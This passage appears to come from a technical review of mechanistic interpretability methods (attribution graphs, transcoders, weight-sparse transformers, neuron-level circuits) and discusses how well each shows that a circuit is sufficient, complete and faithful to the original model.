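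A score can also rise because more features are active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the four transcoders but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best-scoring transcoder. At the extreme, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the model's full MLPs a replacement score of 1.0. A graph of every neuron leaves no error, but it explains no more than a list of the parameters would.

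Taking absolute values can also understate how much a node depends on an error node. Suppose a node receives +6 and −5 from two features and +1 from an error node, for a total of 2. The error node supplies only 1/12 of the absolute input, or about 8%, but half of the total. If the node needs a total of 1.5 to become active, it would be inactive without the error node, even though the features supply 92% of its absolute input.

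### Interventions on the original model

The scores apply to the local replacement model, not the original model, so premise 3 needs separate evidence. Ameisen and colleagues obtained it by changing a feature's activation, applying the corresponding change to the original's MLP outputs, and observing the effects.

One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the attribution graph, one set of pathways estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched 9+9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, but the model answered 91. The first result supports the separation into two sets of pathways, but the graph does not predict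 exactly how the model will fail.

They also ran two broader checks on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. Effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They then made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Premise 3 therefore holds roughly over short distances and poorly over long ones, which is a serious limitation for an explanation that runs from the first layers to the last.

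Some choices in the design of the individual tests made them easier to pass. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so only the later effects are a real test. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Finally, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations to change the output. These features are never negative when the model runs normally, so such interventions violate Craver and colleagues' requirement that experiments stay within the mechanism's normal range of activity.

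*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to the whole approach on philosophical grounds. It compares a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that researchers study to learn about people, and argues that matching outputs cannot show that the replacement and original models share a mechanism. The paper accepts that interventions on the original model reduce this problem, but says they don't remove it because the features still belong to the transcoder.

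The interventions still have some value despite this objection. A feature corresponds to a set of directions in the original network's activations, so changing the feature tests whether those directions matter, wherever the researcher got them from. But the test does not show that the original network computes the feature's value in the way the graph describes.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

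Freezing attention excludes an important part of many mechanisms. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph correctly shows information passing from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph does not show this. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows little more than the model copying the letter from the right option. It does not show how the model identified that option as right.

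The same problem would arise with the Mary and John sentences, because an attribution graph would hold fixed the attention that the S-inhibition heads redirect. The graph could show the model copying "Mary" but not why it copied "Mary" rather than "John". Error nodes do not represent this omission, so the graph could have a high completeness score while leaving out most of the reason for the model's choice.

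The graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make the model say it can't answer. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people suppress the can't-answer features, which therefore don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This is another case in which explaining one run requires comparing it with a contrasting run.

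In other cases, error nodes dominate the circuit. For example, when a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, the model refused. The researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately omit some features when they simplify their graphs into diagrams of the most interesting parts. They do not measure whether those parts are sufficient, because the diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as one that detects a maths problem. This is the earlier distinction between a mechanism and its background conditions. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could exclude features active on every prompt in a family, and so explain only what differs between the prompts.

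### Networks trained to be sparse

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods based on transcoders hide complex computations inside their features, so the circuits they find may partly reflect the researchers' abstractions. Gao and colleagues, working at OpenAI, instead train a transformer in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many components.

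Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and gradually reduces how many it keeps. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

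For each task, they used learned masks to search for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when everything outside it was mean-ablated. Each node is small, such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head, and each edge is a single weight. Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than those in dense models that predicted Python code equally well overall. The circuits also passed the complement test, since removing one severely harmed performance.

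The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in the same MLP is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
4. The model then outputs the matching mark.

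Gao and colleagues also worked out how a model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This explanation makes two predictions outside the original task. In a very long nested list, the average should fall and the model should output too few closing brackets. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model output too many. Both predictions were correct, which is good evidence for the explanation because it meets Geiger and colleagues' requirement that an explanation predict new cases.

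The evidence for premise 1 is therefore much stronger here than for attribution graphs, but it has limits. Gao and colleagues test their circuits by replacing omitted nodes with their averages. In early experiments, they found it much harder to pass a test that replaces those nodes with any value they take on ordinary text, and they say their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard. They also rescale each circuit's final logits after pruning and are unsure whether this is justified. The three circuits they interpreted by hand were ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

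### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model trained on its own is a different network from a dense model, so its circuits explain only the sparse model. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the dense models use a similar method, but different mechanisms can produce the same errors.

To support premises 2 and 3, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with bridges, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. They placed a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP. The training penalises bad translations, as well as bad predictions when a run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. With L places to switch models, there are 2ᴸ ways to combine their layers, but the training covers only those with a single switch.

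The researchers then chose a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark. On a string that began with a double mark, they moved this channel towards its value for a single mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel so that "return True" looked more like "while True", which needs a colon after it. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

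These tests support premise 3 for two channels in a four-layer model. They show that the two networks represent some information in ways the bridge can translate, but not that the dense model carries out the other steps of the sparse circuit. A stronger test would translate changes at every step and check whether the effects match each time. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

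Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to fully interpret a frontier model this way. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) to learn which kinds of circuit to look for. Another option is to train a bridged model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those on which a model might deceive its users.

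### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Premise 2 is necessary only if the circuit and the behaviour are in different networks. Arora and colleagues don't need it because they build circuits from the original model's MLP neurons, with no error nodes. They use a linear approximation of the model to estimate which neurons matter, but they test the resulting circuits in the original model.

Researchers had generally considered neurons unsuitable for sparse circuits because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An MLP computes each neuron's activation separately, then mixes the activations into an output vector. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons seemed unsuitable partly because earlier comparisons used the individual numbers in that vector, which need not correspond to anything in particular. Circuits made from the activations before mixing were about 100 times smaller than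 circuits made from those numbers.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The circuit contained about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, counting a neuron once for each token position where it is used. The circuit nearly matched the full model when the other neurons were mean-ablated, and the model lost nearly all of its preference for the right verb when the circuit was removed. The researchers selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs.

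This is direct evidence about a fairly large model, but it covers only part of the mechanism. The circuit contains no attention heads, and the tests leave the heads in place, just as Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place when they tested their circuit of heads. Agreement often depends on attention. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers", so attention must carry information about the athlete to the end of the phrase. The results also do not show that this is the only group of neurons that would pass the tests.

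The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the model's performance. A list of 200 neurons therefore reveals little about how they work together.

For a more readable example, they asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 neurons with high scores. From these, the researchers picked by hand 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not affect the top answer.

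These experiments show that most of the groups influence the answer, but not that the 23 neurons are enough to produce it. The researchers chose these neurons because they were easy to interpret, so the 234 they left out might include relevant ones with vague descriptions. They used different standards to find the larger circuit and to select the smaller one, so evidence that the larger circuit is sufficient would not show that the smaller one is.

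Transcoders may still give smaller graphs in some cases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons on each token and calculated replacement scores on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons and another did not. The choice between transcoders and neurons therefore depends partly on whether a researcher will accept some unexplained error in return for a smaller graph.

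### What changes with scale

The sufficiency test remains practical in large models because ablating everything outside a circuit takes one run per prompt, however many components the model has. Testing completeness under knockouts becomes impractical as circuits grow, because it requires checking every subset of the circuit. Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of their 26 heads, and a circuit of 200 neurons has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10⁶⁰. A sample of these could easily miss the combination that reveals a hidden duplicate. The 12-node circuit for closing strings has only 4,096 subsets, so a very sparse network could make the full test practical.

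Larger graphs also contain more small effects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, because the others are unlikely to be important and the full graph would take too much memory. For display, it then keeps only the nodes that carry 80% of the influence. A cut-off based on individual effects can omit features that matter together, which researchers can check by ablating all the omitted features at once. A strict sufficiency test also requires removing the error nodes, but the replacement model is then no longer guaranteed to match the original exactly. Without error nodes, the replacement model for the 18-layer network matched the original on only half of the test prompts, even with every feature kept.

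How much the small effects matter depends on what the researcher wants to explain. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reconstruct the most probable part of its output distribution. A small circuit may therefore be enough to explain a contrast between two likely words.

A more complete circuit is then harder to read. The table shows the results when Ameisen and colleagues pruned one attribution graph to different sizes and counted the removed nodes as errors.

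| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Although the prompt only required the model to finish a short acronym, a graph small enough to read at a glance leaves over 40% of the weighted input unexplained. Graphs for other prompts often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, even after pruning.

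Grouping nodes can make a graph smaller without leaving anything out. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the answer. If swapping one of these features for another doesn't change the output, their differences are conditionally irrelevant, and a single node labelled "Digital" can replace all three. Conditional irrelevance is a better reason to simplify than a small effect size, because it depends on what is needed to explain the output rather than on how much detail a reader can tolerate.

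Researchers rarely test groups this strictly. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method worked well enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping. It first reduces each graph, typically from between 600 and 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. It counts a feature towards the replacement and completeness scores only if the feature belongs to a group, so its scores are not comparable with those of Ameisen and colleagues.

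Labels can also be wrong. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature for "6 plus 9" responded to any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could check the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list all the inputs that might activate a feature for harmful requests, so similar mistakes would be harder to find.

Gao and colleagues expect that even with their method, circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models would be extremely large, and that researchers might need automated tools to understand them. They also think capable models might perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description. An explanation of how a model performs such a task could be complete but too complex for any person to understand as a whole.

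None of the replacement or completeness scores above comes from a frontier model released in 2026, although a laboratory may have measured scores for one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the main commercial model in this work, dates from 2024. Its largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model.
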